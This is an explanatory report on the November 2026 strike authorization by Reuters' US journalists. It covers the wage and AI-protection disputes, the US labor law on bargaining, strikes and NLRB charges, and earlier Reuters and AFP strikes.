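# The Reuters strike authorization of November 2026: AI protections, wages and the contract dispute

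## Reuters, its American journalists' union and the expired contract

On 16 November 2026, journalists at the news agency Reuters in the United States voted to let their union call a strike. Their contract had expired the previous December, and more than a year of talks had not produced a new one. The union's bargaining committee may never call a strike. An open-ended strike would be the first since 1980, according to a report by Angela Fu of the journalism institute Poynter, quoted in *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages* (Culpepper, 2026).

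Much of the dispute is about pay, specifically how large a raise everyone should get and how much of the remaining money managers should distribute according to performance ratings. The union also wants to stop managers from doing its members' reporting and writing. Its announcement of the vote, The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026), lists three more demands that the union says management has rejected: human review of AI output, compensation for employees whose jobs AI eliminates, and a share of the money that AI companies pay to license Reuters journalism. Most of the public detail about the talks comes from the union.

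### What Reuters sells, and who owns it

A news agency such as Reuters covers an event once and sells its reports, photographs and video to many newspapers, broadcasters and websites, which publish them unchanged or build their own stories on them. A newspaper with no correspondent in Nairobi can still print a report from there the same morning. In *Nationwide, Reuters journalists authorize strike*, published by the left-wing labor outlet People's World, Gruenberg (2026) writes that newspapers and other media depend on such services for national and world news. Reuters, which dates from 1851, has a second large market in finance, where banks and traders pay for fast headlines on interest rates, company results and oil because such news moves prices. The London Stock Exchange Group carries Reuters news on its trading terminals under a 30-year agreement that it inherited when it bought the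 data company Refinitiv.

A strike would therefore affect the agency's customers before it affected most readers. When the American staff planned a 24-hour strike in August 2022, Reuters alerted its customers the day before, according to Axios' *Reuters U.S. journalists strike for first time in decades* (2022). In November 2026 the union noted that the news calendar included a change of leadership in Congress, a Federal Reserve decision on interest rates, a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and the holiday shopping season. Most of that is market news, which is of little use to financial customers if it arrives late.

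Reuters is the news division of Thomson Reuters, which earns most of its money from other products, including legal and tax products. The company was formed in 2008, when the Thomson Corporation, a Canadian publisher of professional information, took over Reuters. Poynter reported in August 2022 that news had brought in $188 million of the company's $1.61 billion revenue for a quarter, a little under 12%. Those figures are four years old, so they give only a rough idea of the current share.

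The union has used the parent company's success as an argument before. During the previous round of talks, Ross Kerber, a member of the bargaining committee, told Poynter that many news organizations have to decide how to share out sacrifice, and that Reuters was in the opposite position. The company could reply that revenue is not profit and that it may expect each division to justify its own payroll. The 12% figure is also less helpful to the union as a source of leverage, because if the news division stopped earning, almost nine-tenths of the parent's income (on the 2022 proportions) would continue.

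In May 2026 the union filed a legal charge over a podcast producer whose contract Reuters had not renewed. The producer had raised concerns with coworkers about parent company Thomson Reuters' contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, according to TheWrap's *NewsGuild of New York Takes More Legal Action Against Reuters* (2026).

### Who is in the Reuters Guild

The Reuters Guild is a bargaining unit, a group of employees for whom a union negotiates one contract. It includes all full-time reporters, copy editors and photographers, and many of the graphics, video and technical support staff, according to *Reuters U.S. journalists protest against 0.5 pct wage offer* (2026) in The Baron, a website that covers Reuters for its past and present staff. The union put the unit's size at "over 300" in July 2026 and "nearly 300" in November, so about 300 is the safest figure.

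Managers are outside the unit. American labor law gives employees the right to union representation but excludes supervisors, roughly those with authority to hire, discipline or direct others using their own judgment. The editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, and the president of Reuters, Paul Bascobert, are therefore on management's side of the dispute. In *Top editors at Reuters have repeatedly stolen work from unionized staff* (2026), the NewsGuild of New York accuses Reuters of misclassifying several lower-level managers who spend most of their shifts on union work.

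Staff outside the United States are not in the unit either, although their work overlaps with that of the Americans. After Reuters cut editing jobs in New York and Washington in late 2025, The Baron reported fears of more pressure on the London editing desk. Editing could in principle also shift to London during a strike, but work that requires being on site, such as photographing a hearing in Washington, would be harder to move.

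The Reuters Guild covers the whole country, although it is part of the NewsGuild of New York. Staff from seven bureaus took part in the 2022 strike, according to Axios. The Guild's chair is Scott DiSavino, an energy correspondent. The NewsGuild of New York is a local union of nearly 6,000 people, led by its president, Susan DeCarava. It also represents staff at The New York Times, The New Yorker, Time and ProPublica, among others. It is Local 31003 of the Communications Workers of America, a national union whose media arm is the NewsGuild-CWA.

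Each of these workplaces has its own contract, so a deal at Time does not bind Reuters, and the 16 November vote was for the Reuters unit alone. The local provides staff and lawyers and files the charges against Reuters with the government. Its negotiators can also cite as precedents the AI clauses it won at Time and Sports Illustrated in May 2026.

### How collective bargaining works in the United States

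Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a union chosen by a majority of the employees in a unit represents everyone in the unit, including people who never joined the union. The employer may not negotiate pay and conditions with individual employees unless the contract allows it. A bargaining committee, usually made up of members with help from union staff, negotiates with management. If the two sides agree and the members approve, they have a fixed-term contract that covers wages, hours, discipline, layoffs and other matters. The Reuters contract also covers bylines, and the union says it has documented more than 250 breaches of the byline rules since 2025.

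Both sides must bargain in good faith, which the statute describes as meeting at reasonable times and conferring in good faith about wages, hours and other terms of employment. Neither side has to accept a proposal or make a concession, so Reuters breaks no law merely by refusing an AI clause or offering a small raise. It would break the law if its managers refused to meet, withheld information the union needed in order to bargain, or held talks with no intention of agreeing to anything. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a negotiator is insincere or just stubborn, since either may make the same offer. The duty to bargain covers only subjects close to pay and working conditions. An employer may decline to bargain over other business decisions, and the two sides can disagree about whether the duty covers a particular demand.

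The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, enforces these rules for most private employers. A union or an employer that believes the other has broken them can file an unfair labor practice charge, an accusation that the agency's staff then investigate. TheWrap reported after the vote that the Guild had filed five charges since the talks began, alleging bad-faith bargaining and attempts to intimidate employees, among other things.

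The Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Katz* (1962) that an employer may not change pay or conditions on its own while bargaining continues, and the labor board extended that rule to expired contracts. Salaries, health insurance, vacation and most other terms therefore stay as the old contract set them until the two sides agree on new ones or reach an impasse, a deadlock after good-faith bargaining. At an impasse the employer may put its last offer into effect, which is one reason it matters whether the bargaining was in good faith.

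In *Litton Financial Printing v. NLRB* (1991), the Supreme Court named two terms that do lapse when a contract expires: the duty to send new grievances to an outside arbitrator, and the no-strike clause, in which a union promises not to strike while the contract runs. No-strike clauses are common in American contracts, which helps explain why strikes usually come after a contract expires. The loss of arbitration may also partly explain the number of charges at Reuters, because a union that can no longer take a complaint to an arbitrator has more reason to take it to the NLRB.

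The freeze protects employees against a sudden cut, but it can also hold back raises, because a contract's scheduled increases normally end when it expires. If prices rise during a stalemate, staff lose buying power every month, while the delay costs the employer little. A settlement can make up the loss with back pay, but the union has to win that too. A strike, or a credible threat of one, is the union's main way to make delay expensive for management.

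### From the first talks to the November vote

Contract talks at Reuters have been slow before. The previous round began in December 2020 and was still under way in November 2022, when members voted to authorize a strike, three months after their 24-hour walkout. The Baron's *Reuters journalists in US authorise strike* (2022) described those negotiations as "protracted". Dave Gregorio, a veteran desk editor, attributes the difficulty to the change of owner, and wrote on LinkedIn in early 2026 that management had taken a much tougher line on wages since 2008. That is one participant's view, but the length of the last round is consistent with it.

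- Second half of 2025: talks begin. The union called them nearly a year old on 21 July 2026 and more than a year old on 17 November, which puts the start somewhere between late July and mid-November. Late in the year Reuters cuts around ten veteran desk editors and senior editors in New York and Washington through layoffs and buyouts. The total number of Reuters journalists had not fallen over the year, according to The Baron.
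- 27 December 2025: the contract expires.
- February 2026: about ten journalists from New York and Washington appear in a video on the union's LinkedIn page, under the slogan "Not Fair, Not Right", to protest against a wage offer that they call measly.
- April 2026: members picket. This is probably the lunch-break picket outside the Manhattan headquarters that Gruenberg mentions without a date.
- June 2026: the union files a charge over management's response to a silent march through the newsroom, which had followed a picket outside. A security guard had ordered the marchers to stop.
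- 17 July 2026: members hand out flyers about pay in Bascobert's neighborhood. Three days later the union files a charge over managers who do its members' work.
- 4 August 2026: the two sides hold a bargaining session, at which, the union says, management failed to bargain in good faith.
- 10 August 2026: journalists leave newsrooms across the country for an hour. They are protesting against "investigatory meetings" that management had held with people who distributed the flyers, as Roush (2026), in *Reuters journalists protest intimidation*, reports.
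- 16 November 2026: in a one-day vote, 94% of those taking part authorize a strike. The union announces the result on 17 November, the date that Gruenberg gives for the vote itself.

Until November, the members had chosen protests that cost them little, and the longest stoppage lasted an hour. An open-ended strike is a much larger step because strikers generally go without pay. The union's announcements do not make clear why it moved toward one during the autumn, as they contain nothing about Reuters between the August walkout and the vote result.

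The union had also not announced a strike date, a deal or a new round of talks by 30 November. The vote was still the latest Reuters item on the NewsGuild of New York's (2026) online list of 2026 announcements. Two weeks without news is weak evidence about whether a strike or a deal is likely. At the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, the same local announced a strike authorization on 20 March 2026, held a one-day strike 19 days later, on 8 April, and announced a first contract on 31 July.

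### What Reuters has said

In February, a Reuters spokesperson responded to the video by telling The Baron that the company was "fully committed to working with the NewsGuild to reach a mutually agreeable contract" and wanted a quick resolution. In the comments The Baron printed, the spokesperson did not defend the wage offer or the rating system that the journalists had criticized, or dispute their description of either.

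TheWrap asked Reuters for comment in June, after the charge about the newsroom march, and again in November, after the vote. Both times it reported that the company had not immediately responded, which means only that no answer had come by publication. An employer may say little during talks because a public remark about an offer could later be used as evidence in a bad-faith case, or could irritate the people it still has to settle with. The union's account remains largely unanswered, but that doesn't mean Reuters accepts it.

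As a result, most of what the public knows about management's conduct comes from its opponents. DiSavino says managers told the union's negotiators that the staff should feel lucky to have jobs. The account of the flyers also comes from the union's side. Members had posted photographs of the leafleting on social media, including one with an address visible in the background. Management sent the union a cease-and-desist letter asking it to remove the picture, and Roush says the union took down the posts that showed the address. It is reasonable for a company to protect an executive's privacy at home. Whether that justified calling in the journalists who had handed out the flyers is a separate question, which the union has taken to the NLRB.

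## What the vote authorized and what an open-ended strike would be

A strike authorization vote gives a union's bargaining committee permission to call a strike without asking the members again. Reuters journalists stay on the job unless the committee sets a strike date. Federal law does not require a union to hold such a vote, but unions' own rules often do. A committee also has a practical reason to ask first, because a strike that half the staff ignored would weaken the union.

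A strike pledge is more personal, because each employee promises, often by signing a form, to take part if a strike comes. The union had something close to a pledge count before its one-day strike in 2022, when about 90% of the staff it represents had agreed to join, according to The Baron's *US staff plan first Reuters strike in decades* (2022). A picket is a demonstration outside a workplace. Strikers usually picket, but employees can also picket during their lunch break and then return to work. A short walkout is a strike with an end time known in advance, and employees stop work and normally lose pay.

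An open-ended strike has no set end date, so it can be short or long. Fifteen journalists at The Desert Sun, a California newspaper, began one on a Friday in March 2024 after three years of talks on a first contract. Poynter reported that they had a tentative agreement the next day and were back at work on Sunday. Journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette were still on strike after a year, Poynter reported in October 2023.

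The Reuters bargaining committee can now decide whether to call a strike. Members gave it the same power in 2022, but only if the company kept stalling and the talks made no progress, according to the NewsGuild of New York's *Reuters Guild Members Vote Overwhelmingly for Strike Authorization* (2022). The November 2026 announcement contains no such condition, and it gives no deadline or length for a strike. The term "open-ended" comes from Angela Fu's report for Poynter, and the union's own text does not rule out another one-day strike.

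### The count

Nearly 96% of the unit took part in the 2026 vote, and 94% of those voted yes, according to The NewsGuild. That means about 90% of the whole unit voted to authorize a strike. In a unit of 300, that would be about 270 in favor, fewer than 20 against and about a dozen not voting.

Gruenberg reports a 96% yes vote on 94% turnout, which reverses the union's figures of 94% yes on 96% turnout. TheWrap's *Reuters Journalists Overwhelmingly Authorize Strike After Year of Contract Negotiations* matches the union's announcement. Either way, about 90% of the unit voted yes. All the figures come from the union.

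In November 2022, 80% of the unit voted, and 81% of those voters said yes, which is about 65% of the unit. The rise to 90% means that most of the people who stayed away or voted no in 2022 have either changed their minds or left.

It is less certain that 90% would strike. Members who hope never to strike lose nothing by voting yes, and they have a good reason to do so, because a big majority may frighten management into a better offer. Lopsided results are common for that reason. In 1990, Reuters' American staff authorized a strike over health insurance costs and benefit cuts by a margin of more than 20 to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reuters' Employees OK Strike*. The 2026 margin was just under 16 to 1.

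The 2022 figures also show that support in a strike vote can differ widely from participation in a strike. By the union's count, 90% of the unit walked out for a day that August, but three months later only 65% of the unit voted to authorize another strike. Roughly a quarter of the staff had given up a day's pay but did not vote to authorize another strike. In 2026, members have voted in much greater numbers, but the longest stoppage of this round lasted an hour, so management has not yet seen how many of them will give up pay.

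### The strikes of 1980 and 2022

Culpepper quotes Fu as saying that an open-ended strike would be the first since 1980, but the quote doesn't give the earlier strike's cause, length or outcome. Former staff have recalled parts of that strike in The Baron, mostly as they saw it from Europe and from Moscow, where Reuters was covering the Summer Olympics.

The Olympic team in Moscow heard that Reuters journalists in the United States had decided to strike, and met to discuss whether to join them. Terry Williams, a team member, doubted that joining was wise and was told that refusing might end any chance of working on Fleet Street, according to a colleague's tribute, The Baron's *Do you have an appointment?* (2022). Bob Evans, then the Moscow bureau chief, writes in The Baron's *Clare McDermott* (2011) that Britain's National Union of Journalists (NUJ) called its members out on strike in London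 at the end of the first week of the Games. As far as Evans remembers, this was to support the Guild in a dispute with management in New York.

The London operation gives some idea of how Reuters copes without its staff. A former Paris correspondent recalls in The Baron's *Lionel Walsh* (2019) that a small team of managers ran a skeleton service, and the Paris bureau supplied urgent stories at London's request. The Brussels bureau chief, whom Reuters had sent to Moscow to write about politics and atmosphere, ended up reporting on weightlifting. Telegraphists from a print union transmitted only copy that the editor had approved. Manfred Pagel, who spent several days and nights sending out stories in London, remembers in another Baron tribute to McDermott that stories came in slowly enough for him to think about where to put a new sports desk.

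Lionel Walsh of the Paris bureau mediated between the strikers and Gerald Long, the general manager, and the two sides reached a compromise. It is unclear whether that compromise also settled the American dispute, how long the American strike lasted, or what the strikers there won. This account comes from recollections written three or four decades later, which do not cover the pay or conditions at issue in New York.

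The NewsGuild of New York's *Reuters Journalists Walk Off the Job* (2022) called the union's one-day strike in August 2022 the first walkout by the company's journalists in "30+ years". Counting from 1980 would have given 42 years. The two claims are compatible, because 42 is more than 30 and the 1980 date applies only to open-ended strikes, while the union's claim covers any walkout. The "30+ years" figure may refer to the 1990 dispute. Axios attributed a slightly different claim to the union, that staff had not prepared a strike over contract talks in over 30 years, and the 1990 authorization was 32 years earlier. A short stoppage around 1990 would also explain the figure.

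The 2022 strike began at 6 a.m. New York time on 4 August, the day Thomson Reuters announced its quarterly results. Members were protesting against an offer of a 1% guaranteed annual raise and the pace of the talks. The union had proposed 15 bargaining dates for August and said management had turned down all of them. According to Poynter (2022), the next session was not due until 8 September.

The members held their authorization vote on 3 and 4 November, and talks were due to resume on 14 November. The two sides reached a tentative deal in late December, and the unit ratified it unanimously on 28 December, almost five months after the walkout.

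The NewsGuild of New York's *Reuters' Guild Workers Vote Unanimously to Ratify New Contract Agreement with Company* (2023) lists the terms of the contract that expired in December 2025. The contract guaranteed raises of 4%, 3% and 3% over three years and gave each employee $5,000 to make up for two years without a general raise. Small guaranteed minimums for raises awarded by managers brought the total to at least 10.5%. Most staff could work from home three days a week, paid parental leave rose from 12 to 16 weeks, and Reuters accepted a ban on non-disclosure agreements that silence victims of harassment or discrimination. Tim McLaughlin, who then chaired the unit, said the raise was less than some members had wanted but significantly more than the company had offered before, according to The Baron's *New US contract averts Reuters strike* (2022). The company said it was pleased with the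 agreement.

### How a strike puts pressure on a news agency

A strike quickly costs a factory money because it cannot sell goods it has not made. A news agency loses less at first because most of its customers pay by subscription. If the American staff stop work, Reuters produces less but has already sold the service, and it saves about 300 people's wages. In the first days, a strike could even leave the company slightly better off, depending on what it spends on covering their work.

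An open-ended strike would hurt Reuters later, through its customers. A newspaper that also takes the Associated Press (AP) can run an AP story instead, and a bank can watch Bloomberg or Dow Jones headlines. These alternatives help Reuters at first, because a customer who barely notices a gap has little reason to complain. After several weeks they become a danger, because the same customer may ask at renewal why it pays for both. The London Stock Exchange Group is unlikely to abandon a 30-year agreement over one bad week, but it could press Reuters to end the disruption.

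This is the main argument for an open-ended strike over a one-day strike. Managers can prepare for a one-day strike. Before a 24-hour walkout at The Washington Post in 2023, an editor urged staff to write up anything that resembled news in advance, adding "We need to hoard", in an email quoted by Poynter. Reuters could stockpile features and previews in the same way, but not coverage of a Federal Reserve decision or a company's results. The union can therefore make a one-day strike more effective by timing it to coincide with such news, but a single day cannot make customers doubt whether the service will be there next month.

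Reuters would fill the gaps. In 2022 the union expected management to use editors and reporters abroad, and saw the resulting disruption as the point of the strike. Reuters said it had "extensive contingency plans" and would maintain its quality of service. Filling in for strikers is probably easier now than in 1980. Writers in other countries can watch an American press conference online. British law has not protected unions that call sympathy strikes since 1990, so the London staff could not repeat their action without exposing their union to lawsuits. Managers who, according to the union, already spend their shifts reporting and writing would also need little practice. The hardest work to replace would be on-site reporting and stories that depend on sources who take calls only from a reporter they know, and the quality of the cover would fall as the substitutes tired.

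Strikers normally lose their salary from the first day, and the employer may stop paying for their health insurance. The Communications Workers of America, the Guild's national union, has a strike fund, but strike pay generally replaces only part of a journalist's salary. New York pays unemployment benefits to strikers after a waiting period, but Texas does not, so a member in the Houston bureau may run out of money sooner than a colleague doing the same job in Manhattan.

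Lost pay can quickly exceed what a strike wins. Suppose a strike adds one percentage point to the raise in each year of a three-year contract. Pay would be about 1% higher in the first year, 2% in the second and 3% in the third, for a total of about 6% of a year's salary, or three weeks' pay. Without strike pay, anyone who strikes for longer than three weeks loses more than they gain over the contract, whatever their salary. The higher base carries over into later contracts, so a 35-year-old who expects to remain at Reuters has more reason to keep striking than someone close to retirement. The value of AI protections is harder to estimate because it depends on how many jobs would otherwise be lost.

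These costs help explain why newsroom unions rarely strike without an end date. Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, told Poynter that the union largely gave up strikes for nearly 20 years and returned to them around 2021 as contracts became harder to win. In April 2024, Poynter counted dozens of one-day stoppages at media companies over the previous three years but only seven open-ended strikes.

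Some open-ended strikes fail. In 1993 members of the Guild's New York local struck at the bankrupt New York Post as Rupert Murdoch was buying it, and after a week voted to return to work. They had to reapply for their jobs and stood to lose seniority, severance pay and pension benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Post Strikers Vote to End Walkout*. Thomson Reuters is not bankrupt, but an employer's right to replace strikers still matters, and it depends partly on why they are striking.

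The nearest American precedent is a strike at the AP in 1969, which lasted eight days and spread to bureaus in all 50 states. The NewsGuild's *A look back* credits the strike with energizing the leaders who later brought the lawsuit that opened the agency to women and minorities. The union benefited from this over many years, but that is little evidence of how the disruption affected the AP's business.

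### Two tests: AFP in 2026 and Reuters in 2022

Staff at Agence France-Presse (AFP), the third large global news agency alongside the AP and Reuters, went on strike two weeks after the Reuters vote. Their unions wanted €50 more a month from the start of 2027. Management offered €30 from July and a one-time €300 payment in January, and said it could not commit to raises that might push the agency into deficit, according to Arab 48's *"فرانس برس" تواجه إضرابًا عماليًا بالتزامن مع خطة لخفض النفقات* (2026). Advisers to the works council estimated that the unions' demand would cost about €1.2 million, less than 0.4% of the agency's 2025 revenue.

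On Monday 30 November AFP told customers that the strike had disrupted all its French-language services. *Служители на Франс прес стачкуват за по-високи заплати*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reported that management counted 160 strikers, or about 6% of a staff of 2,600. Such wide disruption by so few people suggests that many of them worked on desks that all French copy passes through. The count may also understate support for the strike, because the unions said that technical staff backed it but were working to repair the damage from a cyberattack. The cyberattack could itself have caused some of the disruption.

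On Tuesday an assembly of about 300 employees, in Paris and online, voted to continue the strike for another 24 hours. This fell between a one-day strike and an open-ended one, because staff decided each day whether to continue. They returned to work on Wednesday after what the unions called a change in management's stance, according to the Slovak news agency SITA's *Zamestnanci agentúry AFP sa po dvojdňovom štrajku vrátili do práce* (2026). The unions' description does not make clear whether management had promised more money, or how much.

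AFP's English service and its text services in other languages continued as normal throughout. A strike by 300 Americans seems likely to leave the rest of Reuters' news similarly unharmed, but it probably would not damage the American news as much as the AFP strike damaged the French service. An English-language desk in Asia cannot readily take over a French news service, whereas Reuters editors in London already work in the language of the American report. The Guild's advantage is that customers all over the world buy news about the Federal Reserve and Wall Street, so a weak American report would be noticeable well outside the United States.

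There is little evidence of how much damage Reuters' own strike did in 2022. The union predicted a significant effect on the global media, and the company predicted a brief disruption that it could minimize. Poynter's report that day and The Baron's *Reuters journalists strike across the United States* describe the walkout but mention no missed stories or customer complaints. Both were published too early to include many, and a newspaper editor who replaces a Reuters story with an AP one has no reason to announce it. Investors seem to have been unconcerned, as Thomson Reuters shares continued a rise that had begun in May. The timing of the talks is better evidence, because if one day without American staff had badly hurt the company, it would probably not have let more than four months pass without a deal.

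### Whether the vote alone can produce a contract

The economist John Hicks argued in the 1930s that because a strike costs both sides money, both would do better to sign beforehand the contract they would have signed after it. On this view, strikes happen largely because the two sides disagree about who would give in first, and an authorization vote helps by showing management how much support the union has. If management was counting on a divided staff, a 90% vote gives it a reason to improve its offer.

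Reuters has responded to threats before. In the early 2010s its journalists in London called off a 48-hour strike due to begin at midnight after management raised its offer from 1.75% to a minimum of 2.5%, plus 0.5% based on merit, according to Journalism.co.uk's *Thomson Reuters journalists cancel strike after pay deal*. In 2017, after more than three years of talks, the American staff got a deal two days after they began a work-to-rule, in which employees do only what their contract requires, according to The Baron's *US union says it has tentative contract deal with Reuters* (2017). In 2022 the contract came less than eight weeks after the authorization vote, with no second strike.

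The London case is the most persuasive of these, because the strike had a set date and the offer rose just before it. The 2022 case is less clear, because Reuters had already been through a one-day strike in August and faced a labor board charge, and talks were due to resume anyway. Poynter reported that the same local also led a 24-hour strike in December at The New York Times, where its unit had more than 1,400 members. Any of these could have moved management, and the August strike may have contributed as much to the improved offer as the November vote did.

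A strike threat has not always been enough to produce a deal. The Times unit struck after giving management a week's warning, and the same local's members at ProPublica struck in April 2026 after 92% had authorized it. At Reuters, the two sides were still deadlocked after an earlier authorization, probably the one in 1990, and a further round of talks, according to WatersTechnology's *Reuters, Union Remain In Deadlock Over Severance Pay, Other Issues*. In 2011, Reuters reached agreement with the Guild under legal pressure. The deal followed a 21-hour session with a federal mediator and came hours before the two sides expected the government to issue a complaint against the company, as Talking Biz News' *Reuters reaches tentative three-year agreement with union* reported.

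A vote therefore seems to work best when management also believes a strike is close. The committee has not set a strike date, and members have not yet repeated the one-day strike that preceded the 2022 vote. If this round takes as long from authorization to ratification as the last one did, the unit will have a contract by about 9 January 2027. The subjects in dispute may make that harder, because it is less obvious how to compromise on a right to human review than on a percentage.

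## Unfair labor practice charges and what they change for strikers

An American employer may permanently replace employees who strike for better pay, but not employees who strike over the employer's violations of labor law. The unfair labor practice (ULP) charges at Reuters could therefore matter more for their effect on a strike than for any order the labor board might issue. If Reuters committed one of the alleged violations and that violation helped cause a strike, the strikers could return to their jobs afterward, even if the company had hired replacements. They would have to strike without knowing whether they had this protection, because the board usually rules years later.

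### From a charge to a ruling

An employee, a union or an employer can file a charge for free, normally within six months of the event. The charge goes to a regional office of the NLRB, which for Reuters is in New York. Agents there gather documents and take sworn statements, and the regional director decides whether the evidence supports the charge. According to the NLRB's *Investigate Charges*, this typically takes 7 to 14 weeks. Most charges end at this stage because the two sides settle, the filer withdraws the charge, or the director dismisses it. The filer can appeal a dismissal to an office in Washington within two weeks, but not to a court.

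If the evidence supports the charge, the regional office tries to arrange a settlement. More than 90% of such cases settle at some point, according to the NLRB's *Facilitate settlements*. If talks fail, the regional director issues a complaint, and the agency's lawyers argue the case before an administrative law judge. The losing side can appeal the judge's decision to the five-member Board in Washington, and the Board's decision to a federal appeals court, according to J. J. Keller's *How are unfair labor practice cases processed*.

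The NLRB cannot fine anyone. It can order an employer to rehire an employee with back pay, or to post a notice promising to obey the law. An employer that has refused to bargain is usually ordered to start. In March 2026 the Board declined to make a Philadelphia scrap-metal company compensate employees for the bargaining they had missed (NLRB, 2026). An employer that stalls illegally may therefore save more in wages than the case costs it. A regional director can ask a federal court for a faster order while a case is pending, but only if the Board and the NLRB's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, both agree.

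### How fast the NLRB was working in 2026

The NLRB processed few charges in 7 to 14 weeks. LRI Consulting Services, a consultancy that advises employers, analyzed the agency's records in *The Abruzzo-Era Backlog* (2026) and found that it resolved 26% of the charges filed against employers in 2025 within three months and 38% within six. For charges filed from 2017 to 2019, the shares were 56% and 72%. In May 2026, about 15,300 charges against employers were open, more than half of them for over a year.

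LRI Consulting Services mostly blames Jennifer Abruzzo, the general counsel under President Biden, who told regional offices to clear many kinds of cases with Washington before acting. The agency also had only about 510 field employees in early 2026, for a caseload that needed roughly 670. LRI concedes that it cannot isolate one cause, and because its clients are employers, it has a reason to favor blaming Abruzzo's policy. The counts come from the agency's records.

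Cases that reach the Board take much longer. The Board lacked enough members to decide cases for most of 2025 and regained its quorum on 7 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026). In July it ruled on a case that a judge had decided in May 2021, as another NLRB (2026) summary shows. In June it upheld a ruling that Starbucks had illegally asked employees at two Seattle stores whether they planned to strike, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). The strikes took place between April and July 2023, three years before the Board ordered Starbucks to stop such questioning and post notices.

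The age of the Reuters charges is little indication of their merit. The oldest one still pending had been open for 200 days by 30 November 2026, but 62% of the charges filed against employers in 2025 were unresolved after six months.

The Board's membership also changed in August 2026, when the Senate confirmed James Macy, a lawyer who had represented employers for more than 40 years. His confirmation gave Republicans a 3–1 majority. By custom the Board overturns a precedent only with three votes, so Republicans can now do so without the remaining Democrat. Mondaq's *Senate Confirms Macy + Prouty To Labor Board* (2026) lists bargaining obligations and misconduct during protests among the areas the Board may revisit, both of which are relevant to the charges at Reuters.

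### Economic strikers and ULP strikers

The NLRB's *The Right to Strike* defines economic strikers as employees who want a concession such as higher wages, shorter hours or better working conditions. ULP strikers are protesting an unfair labor practice by their employer. An employer may not fire either group for striking, but it may cover their work during the strike with managers or temporary staff.

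Economic strikers and unfair labor practice (ULP) strikers differ in their right to return to work. Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), employers have been free to hire permanent replacements for economic strikers. When the strike ends, a striker who has been permanently replaced goes on a preferential hiring list, according to the NLRB's *Right to strike and picket*. The employer must offer the striker a suitable job when one opens, unless the striker has found an equivalent job elsewhere. In a small bureau, an opening could take years. A ULP striker gets the job back when the strike ends, even if the employer has to dismiss the replacement.

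Employers' right to hire permanent replacements is limited even in an economic strike. In American Baptist Homes, a 2016 case involving a retirement community, the Board held that an employer breaks the law if it hires permanent replacements for an unlawful purpose, such as punishing employees for striking. The National Law Review's *NLRB Curtails Employers' Right to Hire Permanent Replacements* noted that the Board had not previously examined employers' motives. A Board with a Republican majority could return to that approach.

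A union that wants to change a contract must notify the employer, the federal mediation service and any state mediation agency before it strikes. If it doesn't, economic strikers lose their legal status as employees, but ULP strikers keep theirs. Strikers in either group can lose their right to return through serious misconduct, such as blocking the entrance or threatening a colleague who keeps working.

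Repeated short strikes carry a separate risk that an open-ended strike avoids. The NLRB has held that the law does not protect employees who follow a plan to strike, return to work and strike again. The Guild could probably hold a one-day strike safely, but a series timed to successive Federal Reserve meetings might expose its members to dismissal.

### Deciding what caused a strike

According to the NLRB's guidance, strikers are entitled to immediate reinstatement if they struck "in whole or in part" to protest unfair labor practices (ULPs). A strike can therefore be a ULP strike even if pay is the main reason for it. The union has to show that the employer broke the law and that the violation contributed to the decision to strike, and filing a charge doesn't prove either. To decide whether the violation contributed, the NLRB can examine the wording of the ballot, what members said at strike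 meetings, and what they wrote on picket signs.

CalChamber's *Unfair Labor Practice Strike Defined* explains that an economic strike can also become a ULP strike if the employer breaks the law during it, for example by no longer bargaining in good faith. Strikers whom the employer has not permanently replaced by then gain the stronger protection of ULP strikers.

Unions plan for this. *The Hows, Whys, and Whats of ULP Strikes* (2022), a Labor Notes guide for union activists, recommends trying to "position a walkout" as a ULP strike to protect the strikers. The NewsGuild put the five charges in the opening lines of its November announcement, ahead of the disputes over pay, merit raises, AI and managers' work. A lawyer for the strikers could cite those lines as evidence of what caused the strike. Reuters could answer that the members voted over money and that the union added the charges for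 legal protection. Because a violation need only be a partial cause of the strike, the Guild would probably find it easier to show that link than to prove the violation itself.

A hypothetical reporter in the Chicago bureau earns $100,000 and joins a strike on 1 February 2027. Reuters hires a permanent replacement in the fourth week. On 15 March the union ends the strike and offers, without conditions, to bring everyone back.

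If this was an economic strike, Reuters can keep the replacement, and the reporter waits on the hiring list, without a salary from Reuters, until a suitable job opens. If it was a ULP strike, the reporter gets the old job back in March. If Reuters refuses and the Board rules three years later that the company was wrong, Reuters would owe the reporter the job and about $300,000 in back pay, minus any earnings from other work. For 50 such reporters, back pay could reach $15 million. In either kind of strike, the reporter would not be paid for the six weeks on strike.

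The delay puts both sides at risk. Reuters could owe a large sum for a decision it made in good faith on a lawyer's advice. The reporter probably could not wait three years for a ruling without taking another job, and might then lose the case. In its public comments on the talks, the company has not threatened to replace strikers permanently. If management has done so in private, a valid charge would make the threat much less credible.

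### The charges against Reuters

The union has filed six charges since July 2025 under three parts of the National Labor Relations Act. Section 8(a)(1) bars employers from interfering with employees who act together over their working conditions. Section 8(a)(3) bars employers from discriminating over union activity, and section 8(a)(5) bars them from refusing to bargain in good faith.

| Filed | Allegation | Section | Status |
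|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2025 | Refusal to hold bargaining sessions open to all members | 8(a)(5) | Withdrawn, September 2025 |
| 14 May 2026 | Retaliation against a podcast producer | 8(a)(1) and 8(a)(3) | Open |
| 16 June 2026 | Interference with a newsroom march | 8(a)(1) | Open |
| 20 July 2026 | Managers taking union members' work | 8(a)(5), judging by the union's description | No ruling announced |
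| 5 August 2026 | Refusal to bargain, and bargaining in bad faith | 8(a)(5) | Open |
| 10 August 2026 | Coercive questioning of members who distributed flyers | 8(a)(1) | Open |

The 2025 charge was about who could attend the talks. *Reuters union files unfair labor practice charge* (Roush, 2025) reports that the union wanted sessions open to its members, while Reuters would meet only the bargaining committee. Journalists ran the emails between the two sides through the company's own AI software, which produced the answer that the employer "appears to be attempting to place an unlawful precondition on bargaining". This was an effective way to embarrass the company, but the answer is weak legal evidence because it depended on the emails and question the journalists supplied. Reuters could also have made the same argument against the union, since insisting on open sessions is a condition too.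 The company did not reply to Roush's request for comment.

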